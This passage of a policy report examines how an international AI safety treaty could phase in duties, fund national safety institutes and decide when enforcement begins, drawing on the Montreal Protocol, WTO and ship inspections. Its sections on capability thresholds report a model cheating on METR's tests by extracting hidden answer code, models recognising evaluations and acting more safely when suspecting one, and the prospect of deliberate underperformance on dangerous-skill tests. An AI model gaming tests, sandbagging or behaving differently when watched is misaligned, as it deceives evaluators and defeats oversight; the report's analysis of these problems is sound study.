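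The hardest early case was Russia, which needed help but did not qualify for grants from the Fund. The Soviet Union had been a major producer of CFCs, and Russia inherited its obligations as an industrialised country, so it had no ten-year delay and owed contributions to the Fund. In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the deadline of 1 January 1996 for ending CFC production. The Implementation Committee treated this as a self-report. That December the parties supported international aid for Russia, but wanted a detailed phase-out plan and regular reports in return, and restricted its exports of the chemicals outside the former Soviet states. Russia objected, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway. The money came largely from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund for environmental projects. Russia closed its CFC production at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

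The parties' treatment of Russia looks much like staged enforcement, except that the help and the restrictions started together. The parties were more lenient about Russia's debts. By April 1996, it owed the Multilateral Fund more than $54 million, about 8 per cent of the Fund's budget for its first six years, and the parties had taken no formal decision about the debt.

The parties later turned the export restriction into a general rule. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A* covers a party that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot stop producing a chemical for its own market by the deadline. The party gets more time, but in the meantime it must ban exports of used and recycled stocks of the chemical, except for destruction.

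### Trade limits for countries outside the treaty

A country that refused to join still faced pressure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Later clauses extended the bans to other chemicals and to products containing them. A country without its own chemical plants would lose its suppliers if it stayed out.

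A non-party can avoid the bans by providing data that show it fully complies with the treaty's limits, so the bans depend more on a country's conduct than on whether it has joined. Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for producing or using the chemicals, and may not give new subsidies or aid for exports that would help produce them. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing substitutes, is exempt.

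Governments wanted the trade bans to attract members and to stop production from moving to non-member countries. Brack, in a chapter on the treaty's trade rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. The bans and the Fund influenced the same governments at the same time. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed in 1990 to create the Fund, by which time the import ban was already in force.

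### How much of the success was due to support

KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances and that the ozone layer is recovering. But how much the Fund contributed is uncertain, because developing countries received the delay, the money and the threat of trade bans together, and no comparable group received only one of them.

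The problem was also unusually easy to solve. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the same companies could sell the substitutes. Switching to them cost far less than many people had predicted. A refrigerator factory that accepted a grant for new equipment could keep selling refrigerators.

Frontier AI resembles this in that only a few firms can train the most capable models. A serious difference is that a state that gives up a more powerful model cannot buy a safe equivalent that does the same work. Its rivals may also gain an advantage that a grant would not offset.

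Scientists can also check what governments report under the ozone treaty by sampling the air. They have found that emissions of HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas now covered by the treaty, do not match the figures countries declare. Air sampling cannot detect a training run, so an AI agreement would have to build its independent checks from the beginning, and help with verification should be among the first things it funds.

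### Who should qualify for help with AI

Article 5 sorts countries by two public facts, which prevents arguments but put Russia in the wrong group. An AI agreement that used national income alone would make similar mistakes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers of advanced chips that did not yet have effective rules for frontier AI. Both can pay for a safety institute but may at first have nobody to run it.

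Drafters could deal with this by setting separate eligibility rules for expertise and money. Any party whose record at accession shows that it lacks staff or legal powers could ask for training and borrowed testers, but only poorer parties would receive grants. Richer parties would pay for the training and testers they use.

The Multilateral Fund spends most where consumption is highest, and a similar approach would suit an AI agreement, which could give priority to states that have large data centres or will soon have them. But a fund that helped only those states would give the others little reason to join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites a UN count in which 118 of the 193 member states had taken part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. Most of the 118 were developing countries.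 A modest grant to each new party, like those that fund national ozone units, would at least pay for an official to respond when another government reports an accident.

### What the support should pay for, and the cost

The duties in an AI safety agreement suggest six kinds of help. Drafters should consider the particular risk of each kind before promising it.

| Support | What it lets a party do | Main risk |
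|---|---|---|
| Trained evaluators | Test models and question developers' own results | Developers hire them away |
| Access to models and computing power | Run tests on the systems that the rules cover | The same computing power can train models |
| An incident reporting office | Collect reports of accidents and warn other parties | A leaked report tells attackers where a system is weak |
| Security for model weights | Protect the files that make up a trained model from theft | Tighter secrecy also hides work from inspectors |
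| Inspectors | Check data centres and records of chip use | They learn trade secrets |
| Verification tools | Compare declared computing with actual use | A state learns how to evade them |

Evaluators are probably the scarcest resource, since a public institute has to compete for them with firms that pay far more. If local staff are trained abroad and sent home, they may leave for industry. Lending a new institute experienced testers for a year or two, with local staff working beside them, would let it do some model testing from its first month. Access to models has to come from the developers, and a poor state has little power to insist on it. The states that host those developers could therefore promise access on their behalf, as a contribution in kind.

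Even rich parties would struggle to meet a duty to secure model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection, and Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top of the scale offers protection against a hostile state. An AI agreement could borrow from Article 4A, under which a country that misses a CFC deadline may not export its used stocks. A party still building up its security could similarly agree not to receive or store the weights of the most dangerous models.

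Verification tools can be simple at first. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Inspectors could then visit a few racks to check whether anyone has tampered with the chips. A state without a computing industry could learn to do both with borrowed equipment.

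The Canadian institute's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. When the government launched it in 2024, it promised C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Thirty institutes of that size would cost C$300 million a year, or about C$900 million (roughly US$650 million) over a three-year support phase. Governments have already raised money on this scale for a shared problem through the Multilateral Fund, whose budget was smaller than this for 2021–23 and larger for 2024–26.

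The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It may be too high because salaries are lower in many of the states that would need help. But it could also be too low, since Canada could build on some of the world's best-known AI research centres and the sum excludes data-centre security and a supply of computing power. Sharing tools and institutes would reduce the cost. The World Internet Conference proposes common testing platforms, test datasets and risk assessment tools that every national regulator could use, and such software costs little to copy. Several small neighbours could also share one institute, if each gave the institute's staff the legal right to inspect.

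### Who pays, and for how long

Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries pay for support because they caused most of the damage. The equivalent payers for AI are the states that host frontier developers. They collect taxes from those developers and would benefit most from competent regulators abroad, but they would also face the toughest duties and may feel that they are already contributing enough.

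Other proposals would bring in more funders. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who organised the 2025 Paris AI summit, called beforehand for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. The World Internet Conference proposes AI development funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, bonds, and public-private partnerships to build computing centres. It also suggests debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Debt relief would suit a staged agreement because donors would pay only after a country met its targets. The other proposals would mostly finance AI development. If an agreement counted that money as a contribution to safety, it could produce many new data centres without adding any inspectors.

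The support phase should last longer for some duties than for others. A government can name a contact point for accidents within weeks, but it may need two or three years to hire testers and pass a law giving them a right of entry. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement similarly lets developing members sort their duties by the time and help each requires. A ten-year period for every duty, like the one the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries for CFCs, would be far too long for frontier AI.

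Drafters should also set the funding period separately from the period of exemption from penalties. The ten-year delay for CFCs ended long ago, yet the Multilateral Fund still gives grants. A party can face sanctions for missing its current obligations while it receives help with the next ones. If the two periods had to end together, donors would have a reason to cut funding early, and recipients would have a reason to prolong the exemption.

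### Conditions for keeping the help

An AI agreement should include Article 5's protection for parties that report missing support, because no government should be penalized for failing to use testers that never arrived. Without limits, however, a party could use the protection to stall. The notification should name the promised item that has not arrived and suspend only the duties that depend on it. A state still waiting for its testers would be excused from testing, but it would still have to report accidents and keep its laboratories below the training limit. The protection should end when the item arrives.

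Donors can also pay in instalments and require a result before each one. A government might receive its first grant on joining, the second after its parliament gives inspectors a right of entry, and the third once its institute has completed a test alongside a foreign partner. These conditions place very little burden on an honest party. If a party only wants the money, donors will find out when it first misses an instalment, rather than at the end of the support phase.

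The body that judges compliance should know what help each party has received, as the Implementation Committee does. It should be able to offer more help or recommend a penalty in the same decision, so that two institutions don't delay a mixed case like Russia's by arguing over which of them is responsible for it.

### Belfield's path to an international agency

Belfield's plan shows how a support system for AI could grow out of existing institutions. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and carries out inspections. The AI agency would likewise help members with skills, access to AI and computing infrastructure, as well as set safety standards and monitor compliance with them.

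He describes five phases. National safety institutes begin by evaluating a new generation of frontier models, which gives governments shared evidence about the dangers. The institutes then build secure ways to exchange data and test together. In the third phase, governments use the international AI summits to turn their common practices into agreed safeguards. The fourth phase is monitoring, which starts with checks that companies have published what they promised and later uses remote signals from chips. The last phase consists of trial audits and inspections of data centres.

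Penalties come from a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would start with a register of advanced chips and add audits and security features in the hardware. Eventually they would refuse to export large quantities of such chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by coming into compliance. Belfield argues that the threat would stay effective longer than most embargoes because chips go out of date too quickly for a state to rely on a stockpile.

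This order, with help and shared testing before chip restrictions, is close to staged enforcement. But Belfield's phases describe how an institution grows, and he gives no date or finding that would move a particular state from one stage to the next. He expects such institutions to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA agreed its model for inspections only thirteen years after it was founded. He also thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes China. Excluding China would leave one of the two main host states outside both the support and the monitoring. The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and he concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if that changed.

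### How support can go wrong

Safety aid can speed up the activity it is meant to control. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Computing power poses a similar risk, since a cluster large enough to run demanding evaluations can also train a model. Training evaluators carries a risk too, because they learn how to draw dangerous abilities out of a system and some will later work for developers. The ozone treaty restricts non-parties' access to production technology but not to technology for recycling or substitutes, which suggests a way to limit the damage. Donors could keep the computers at home, under their own control, and give recipients remote access only for approved tests. Recipients may reasonably complain that this leaves them dependent on foreign machines, and some will refuse to join on such terms.

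The money may also fall short. The ozone treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the parties approved $695 million in Kigali in November 2026. That figure needs confirmation because it could be a transposition of the previous budget, $965 million. If it is right, the parties agreed to little more than half of the lowest estimate.

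A shortfall of this size slows the work and, under a clause like the one in Article 5, gives every recipient a legal excuse not to comply. Donors can therefore keep the enforcement phase from starting by paying too little, and a government that wanted to shield an ally could do this deliberately. Drafters could protect the agreement by collecting the first three years' money before the duties begin and by treating unpaid contributions as a separate breach. As of the spring of 1996, the ozone parties had not treated Russia's unpaid contributions this way.

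Some parties will come to depend on the help. The Multilateral Fund's expert panel expects funding needs of $600 million to $700 million for 2033–35, more than forty years after the Fund began. Much of this reflects new duties, since the parties have kept adding groups of chemicals, and AI rules will surely change faster than that. But an institute whose salaries all come from abroad will close when the donors leave. The World Internet Conference finds the opposite problem in existing AI programmes, which are mostly short projects that end before local institutions can operate without help. Donors could avoid both problems by paying the whole cost in the first year and a smaller, published share each year after that, so that the recipient's finance ministry knows from the start what it will have to take over.

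Delay is also risky because the computation needed for a dangerous model falls as training methods improve. A breach that inspectors could have detected at the start of a long support phase may be much harder to detect by the end.

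## Choosing what ends the support phase

Drafters can choose among four triggers for ending the support phase. They can set one date for every party or let each party set its own. They can also have enforcement begin after a failed compliance review, or once an AI system passes a set level of capability or training compute. The best trigger may differ from one duty to another.

### Four criteria for a trigger

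The closest work on this choice concerns the opposite decision, when to loosen an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that the NATO members and China have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and asks what should happen before they raise the cap. He proposes four criteria for such a condition:

- Accuracy: the condition tracks the real risk, even when firms with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
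- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty: states keep enough control over their own position to be willing to join and stay.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

These criteria also suit a trigger for sanctions, with some changes. Firms would try to meet a condition that loosens limits, whereas a party that fears penalties will try to keep the trigger from being met. Mistakes also have different consequences. If the parties raise a cap too early, everyone may train larger models, but if they wrongly move a party to the enforcement phase, they may punish an innocent state while the others watch.

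Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would therefore accept unfamiliar arrangements. For sanctions, verifiability should probably rank higher, because the accused party will dispute the finding and the other parties must be able to defend it.

Of the grades below, only those for the fixed date are Finke's. The others apply his criteria to triggers that he did not grade.

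| Trigger | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Date the party sets | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Failed compliance review | High, if repeated | Medium | Low | High |
| Compute threshold | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Capability threshold | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

### One date for everyone

Nobody can dispute that a date has arrived, but its arrival doesn't show whether a party has complied, or why not. A deadline also soon loses its force if most parties miss it. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments had to submit new emission plans by February 2025. By that September, only 57 of the 194 parties had done so, according to figures that Finke cites. Automatic penalties would have required the parties to punish 137 of their own number, which they could not have done.

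Finke also warns that firms may prepare for a date they know in advance. If developers expect a limit to expire, they can spend the last months getting ready to expand. In a staged agreement, they would instead rush to finish their riskiest training runs just before penalties begin. Lobbyists would also know when to press governments for a postponement. A stepped schedule like the Montreal Protocol's reduces both problems, because less depends on any one date.

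A fixed date is most useful as an outer limit. A party's exemption from penalties would end on that day, even if reviews were slow or the party repeatedly asked for more time. Reviewers would still have to find a breach before anyone imposed a sanction.

### A date that each party sets

The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement commits members to simpler and faster customs procedures. According to TFA Database's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, each poorer member decides how to sort the agreement's provisions into three categories. A developing country must carry out Category A provisions as soon as the agreement enters into force. It may set a later date for Category B provisions. Category C is for provisions that the country can carry out only with outside help, and for these it must set a date and list the help it needs.

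Its dates become binding gradually. A developing country gives provisional dates at the start and normally has one year to confirm those in Category B. For Category C, the country and its donors have a year to report what help they have arranged and another 18 months to report progress, when the country must also give a definite date. The least-developed countries get about five and a half years to do the same. A country that neither gives a date nor asks for more time must comply within a year of the missed deadline, so it gains little by staying silent.

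A developing country that expects to miss a date must warn the committee of members at least 120 days in advance. It can then take up to 18 more months without anyone's permission, and a least-developed country can take up to three years. Longer or repeated extensions need the committee's approval.

If the committee refuses an extension, or if unforeseen events prevent one, a country that still lacks the capacity to implement a Category C provision can declare that it is unable to comply. The committee then has 60 days to set up a group of five independent experts, balanced between nationals of developing and developed members. The experts examine the country's own assessment and make a recommendation within 120 days. Meanwhile, no other member can bring a WTO dispute against the country on that issue. For a developing country, this protection lasts until the committee first meets after receiving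 the recommendation. For a least-developed country, it lasts until the committee decides or until 24 months after that meeting, whichever comes first.

The least-developed countries also get grace periods in which other members cannot bring disputes against them. These last six years from the agreement's entry into force for Category A provisions, and eight years from the date a country implements each provision in the other categories. Other developing countries get two years, for Category A only.

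This approach has advantages for an AI agreement. A ministry that chooses its own deadline will find it hard to claim later that the deadline was unreasonable. It must also list the help it needs, so donors know what to deliver and reviewers know what to check. The experts come in only after the country has tried the easier remedies, so they can concentrate on the doubtful cases.

But the time limits are far too long for AI. A least-developed country could take five and a half years to set a Category C date, choose one two years away, and then claim the automatic three-year extension. With the eight-year grace period added, other members could not bring a dispute for 18 and a half years. Even a developing country outside this group could add four years to whatever interval it chose. Other members can tolerate slow customs procedures because these mainly harm a country's own traders, but when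 a country is slow to supervise an AI developer, much of the risk falls on people elsewhere.

An AI agreement could keep the three categories and set a maximum delay for each duty. One automatic six-month extension would cover a failed recruitment round or a delayed bill. The categories should exclude duties of restraint, such as staying below a training limit, because the states most tempted to break these duties would choose the latest dates.

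### How often a review would be wrong

Of these triggers, only a compliance review depends on what the party has done. It also takes more control away from the party, because outsiders make the finding. The Montreal Protocol's committee has worked this way for more than thirty years. But reviewers make mistakes, and when breaches are rare, even good reviewers can be wrong in most of their findings of non-compliance.

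Suppose reviewers carry out 1,000 reviews, and the party under review is in breach in 5 per cent of them. The reviewers catch 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly accuse 10 per cent of the parties that comply. They will find 45 of the 50 breaches, but they will also accuse 95 innocent parties. Only 45 of their 140 adverse findings are correct, so a party with one adverse finding has a 32 per cent chance of being in breach.

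Suppose a second team independently examines those 140 cases with the same error rates. On average, it will confirm 40.5 of the true breaches and 9.5 of the false alarms. Two adverse findings therefore mean an 81 per cent chance of breach. But requiring both findings also raises the share of breaches that go unpunished from 10 to 19 per cent.

It is hard to make the two teams' findings independent. If both teams rely on the same faulty chip records, the second will repeat many of the first team's mistakes. If it repeats half of the first team's false accusations, there is only a 46 per cent chance that a breach occurred when both teams report one. One team could work from chip records while the other visits sites and interviews staff.

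The result also depends on which parties the reviewers examine. The 5 per cent rate might suit a routine review of every member. But if half of the parties reaching the end of a support phase still fall short, a party with one adverse finding has a 90 per cent chance of being in breach. Reviewers can therefore trust a single finding more when they already have good reason to examine the party.

Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 90 per cent of breaches if parties cheat deliberately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheat uses whichever route inspectors are least likely to notice, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Inspectors might be excellent at checking declared data centres but detect only 40 per cent of undeclared ones. If all cheats used undeclared centres, a single adverse finding would mean only a 17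 per cent chance of breach, and most cheats would never receive one.

Testers of AI models face a similar problem with rare faults. *The Verification Tax* (2026) examines how many samples it takes to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. As the model's error rate falls, the number of samples needed for a meaningful check grows at least with the inverse square of that rate. Halving the error rate roughly quadruples the minimum, so better models may take more work to audit.

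### How sure the parties should be

Whether a 32 or an 81 per cent chance is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let P be the chance that the party is in breach, F the cost of a wrongful sanction and M the cost of a missed breach. If the parties impose the sanction, their expected cost is (1 − P) × F. If they do nothing, it is P × M. The sanction is the cheaper choice when

P > F / (F + M)

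If a wrongful sanction and a missed breach are equally harmful, the chance of breach must exceed 50 per cent to justify sanctions. One finding in the routine review is not enough to meet that threshold, but two are. If a wrongful sanction is three times as harmful as a missed breach, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, which two findings just exceed. If a missed breach is three times as harmful as a wrongful sanction, the threshold falls to 25 per cent and one finding is enough.

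The formula assumes that the sanction prevents all the harm of the breach. If it prevents only half, M should be halved, and if F and the original M are equal, the parties would need to be 67 per cent sure of a breach. Governments will also disagree about F and M. A host state will think first of the losses a wrongful sanction would cause its firms, while a neighbour will think of the harm an accident would do to its people. The parties should agree on the standard of proof before anyone is accused.

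The parties can also reduce F by starting with a milder measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from least to most burdensome: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of a computing cluster and a partial penalty. If a wrongful investigation does a ninth as much harm as a missed breach, a 10 per cent chance of a breach is enough to justify investigating. The reviewers' first adverse finding could therefore lead to an investigation, while a ban on chip exports would require a second.

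### What ship inspections show about small numbers

Another way to limit mistakes is to judge a party on its record over several years. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement among European maritime authorities and Canada, does this for flag states, the countries where ships are registered. Port inspectors detain a ship if they find serious faults. Every year the Paris MoU places flag states on a white, grey or black list according to how many of their ships were detained over three years.

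Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets the normal detention rate, p, at 7 per cent. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

upper limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

lower limit = N × p − 0.5 − z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

where z is 1.645, for 95 per cent certainty. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. Those in between are grey.

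With 100 inspections, the expected number of detentions is seven. Multiplying the square root, 2.55, by z gives 4.20, so the limits are 11.7 and 2.3. Rounded to whole numbers, this puts a flag on the white list if it has about 2 detentions or fewer and on the black list if it has more than 12. With 30 inspections, the smallest number that the Paris MoU accepts, the limits are 4.9 and −0.7. Because the lower limit is negative, by the formula alone even a flag with no detentions cannot get on the white list. The lower limit becomes positive only at 50 inspections.

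The published lists are slightly more lenient than the formula. In the lists valid from July 2026, Paris MoU placed Canada and Poland on the white list after 35 and 43 inspections respectively, with no detentions. It may treat a perfect record as good enough, although its explanatory note contains no such rule. India is on the grey list with one detention in 45 inspections, so one detention can decide the result for these small flags. Viet Nam is on the black list with nine detentions in 44 inspections. A small sample can thus provide strong evidence of poor compliance, but little evidence that compliance is good.

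Flags with fewer than 30 inspections appear on none of the lists. The Paris MoU's *Flags meeting low risk criteria* notes that some of these flags therefore cannot have their ships classed as low risk, even after an audit through the International Maritime Organization. An AI agreement could be just as unfair to a small state if it required a long inspection record before granting any privilege.

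Frontier AI has too few developers, perhaps a dozen, for this method to work well. A wider group of 16 signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). If reviewers examine each developer four times a year and 7 per cent is again the normal failure rate, a developer with exactly that rate has a 42 per cent chance of a perfect record after three years. Reviewers would need 42 clean reviews in a row, which would take more than ten years, to be 95 per cent sure that a developer's true rate was below 7 per cent. But three failures in twelve reviews would be strong evidence of a problem, since a developer with the normal rate would have a less than 5 per cent chance of failing three or more.

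False alarms also matter more in a small field. If all twelve developers comply and reviewers wrongly accuse 10 per cent of those they examine, each round has a 72 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. Requiring two independent findings reduces this to 11 per cent. After single reviews, a host state with six compliant developers would have a 47 per cent chance of facing an accusation in each round, because it has more firms to examine. Reviewers should therefore compare countries' failure rates, as the Paris MoU does, rather than their numbers of failures.

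Reviewers could collect more data by counting many small checks, such as chip audits or whether accident reports arrive on time. This would help them assess routine duties, but it would be of little help in judging a new model, which may have abilities that none of the developer's earlier models had. Reviewers have to study each new model closely, and the parties should not relax their scrutiny because the previous twelve cases went well.

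### Compute thresholds

A treaty could also end the support phase when a developer in a party's territory crosses a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues, quoting earlier research, describe training compute as an "initial filter" for risky models. It is useful for this because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Chips are also easier to track than software because they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers.

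Compute becomes a weaker indicator of danger as training methods improve. Developers can also copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, or adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training. Any of these could keep a dangerous system below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all the threshold rules it compares attach duties to the compute used in training but not to the compute used to run the finished model, although extra compute at that stage can also improve performance.

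The parties would have to revise the threshold often. Scholefield and colleagues review one treaty draft that calls for a meeting at least once a year, and a proposal from two other researchers that suggests revision as often as every couple of months. Frequent revision keeps the threshold relevant but makes it harder for a government to know when its support will end.

A developer that crosses a compute threshold has not necessarily done anything wrong, so the crossing cannot justify a sanction, but it can show that a state needs to be ready sooner. A country with no large training runs can safely take three years to build its institute. If a developer there announces a run above the threshold, the agreement could require the country to finish within months or make the developer wait. The deadline would then depend partly on the risk inside the country, and the state could anticipate when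 it would move up.

### Capability thresholds

Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly. Many developers already use them in their safety policies, through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, which require the developer to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. In 2025 several developers announced that a model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. A treaty would have to state what happens when testers cannot rule this out, because they will often be in that position.

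Company practice offers only weak precedent for an agreement between states. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that individual companies have clear triggers but coordinate little with each other. It also reports that Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Under a treaty with such a clause, one party's breach could loosen everyone's duties.

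The companies also measure different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares their rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's depend on how much additional harm to expect from it. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold.

National law offers little help here. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that rules aimed at capability were concentrated in the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. It concludes that negotiators addressing the most severe risks would struggle to find national practice to build on.

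Better drafting can solve only part of the problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over red lines, meaning thresholds that should trigger a strong response. Even supporters described a conflict between precision and relevance. One of them said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A score on a named test is easy to check, but developers can train for the test, and it may not measure the actual danger. A threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger directly, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model has reached it.

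### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 an evaluation showed how unstable even a precise number can be. The American research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how the evaluators scored such attempts, as METR (2026) reported:

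| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

If a treaty had set its threshold at 40 hours, or one working week, the model would have been below it by the first method and above it by the others. None of these choices is obviously dishonest. The first is METR's standard method, but a model that can break into the test's own files has shown a skill that should matter in a safety agreement.

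METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This was probably sensible, but it means that expert judgement settled the question rather than a measurement, and an accused government would certainly challenge such a judgement.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. Evaluators whose findings can trigger sanctions would need a guaranteed right to report those findings to the other parties.

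### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also have to consider that a model may behave differently when tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models records of tests and of ordinary use, and asked which were which. Each model's score can be read as the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of ordinary use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best.

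This experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or act on their conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extends the finding to 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on test scores can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Evidence on behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. Yet the study found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes overall. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was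 probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

If the difference is real, tests will make some models look safer than they are. A model might also deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous skills, and its developer would have little reason to investigate if a higher score would end the support phase. Cheating on METR's tasks, however, could make a model look more capable than it was. Because the errors can go either way, evaluators cannot correct for them with a simple safety margin.

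For these reasons, a model evaluation should not lead directly to sanctions. A worrying result could start a compliance review and, if the danger seems urgent, a temporary pause while evaluators retest the model with another method. The pause requires less certainty than a sanction because the parties can lift it quickly. A reassuring result should not stop a review justified by other evidence.

### Duties that cannot wait

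All of these triggers are based on the assumption that the parties can tolerate a failure for a while. Some proposals reject that assumption for the gravest risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would bar the parties from developing artificial superintelligence and require them to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. According to its commentary, a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The agreement would have to stop a threat from ever appearing, unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains one that already exists.

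The cost formula supports this position. If M is 99 times F, the parties should act when the chance of breach exceeds 1 per cent. In a group where 5 per cent of parties are in breach, each member's chance of breach would exceed that threshold before any review. This justifies checks and limits that apply to everyone from the first day, although punishing every member would be absurd. Finke reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, committed states mainly to research and left binding limits for later. Ozone depletion was slow enough to allow this. Because AI develops much faster, he argues, restrictions should apply from the first stage, and only the conditions for relaxing them should be left for later.

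The main objection is that governments may refuse to join. Finke himself expects states to be less willing to enter an agreement that takes too much control from them, and more likely to break it if they join. An agreement without a support phase offers no protection against a state that stays outside.

Suppose a state has a 50 per cent chance of joining if its duties begin at once and a 90 per cent chance if it gets a three-year support phase. With immediate duties, no treaty duty would restrain its developers for an average of five of the next ten years, because half the time the state never joins. With the support phase, the average is 3.7 years, based on a 90 per cent chance of three years and a 10 per cent chance of ten. On these assumptions, the support phase is better, and would be at any length up to about four and a half years.

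The answer changes if the danger is likely to arrive within three years, because the support phase then leaves the state unrestrained for the whole period, while immediate duties reduce the average unrestrained time to a year and a half. In that case, only a support phase shorter than 16 months would be worth offering. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. But anyone who defends a support phase for such a duty has to believe that it will bring in many more states and that the danger is still some way off.

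The first belief is hard to hold about the United States and China, because both have the means to comply and the obstacle is political. Either government might still want a grace period, but mainly to cheat without penalty, as in the repeated-game example.

A smaller state may have a better reason to ask for time, since it cannot inspect a data centre without inspectors. But it can refuse to license very large data centres until it has them. Its duty of restraint could therefore begin at once, while it receives staff training and money, much as the ozone parties combined aid for Russia with limits on its exports. The state might lose a valuable investment, so other parties could offer it remote access to computing power abroad, for work below the training limit, until its inspectors are ready.

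## Deciding on a breach, and how fast

When reviewers report that a party has fallen short, or another government suspects it of breaking a duty that had no support phase, someone has to decide whether there was a breach. Treaties usually divide this work into a report, a request for clarification, an investigation, a hearing, a decision and perhaps an appeal. Each step lowers the risk of punishing an innocent party, but also gives a guilty one more time to continue the breach.

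### Who can raise a suspicion

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had a compliance committee with two branches. The facilitative branch gave advice and arranged help. Before and during the years that an emissions limit covered, it could also warn a country that it was off course. After those years, the enforcement branch judged whether the country had met its limit. It could declare a party in breach and apply penalties. This staged design used a fixed date as its trigger, although only industrialised countries could reach the second stage.

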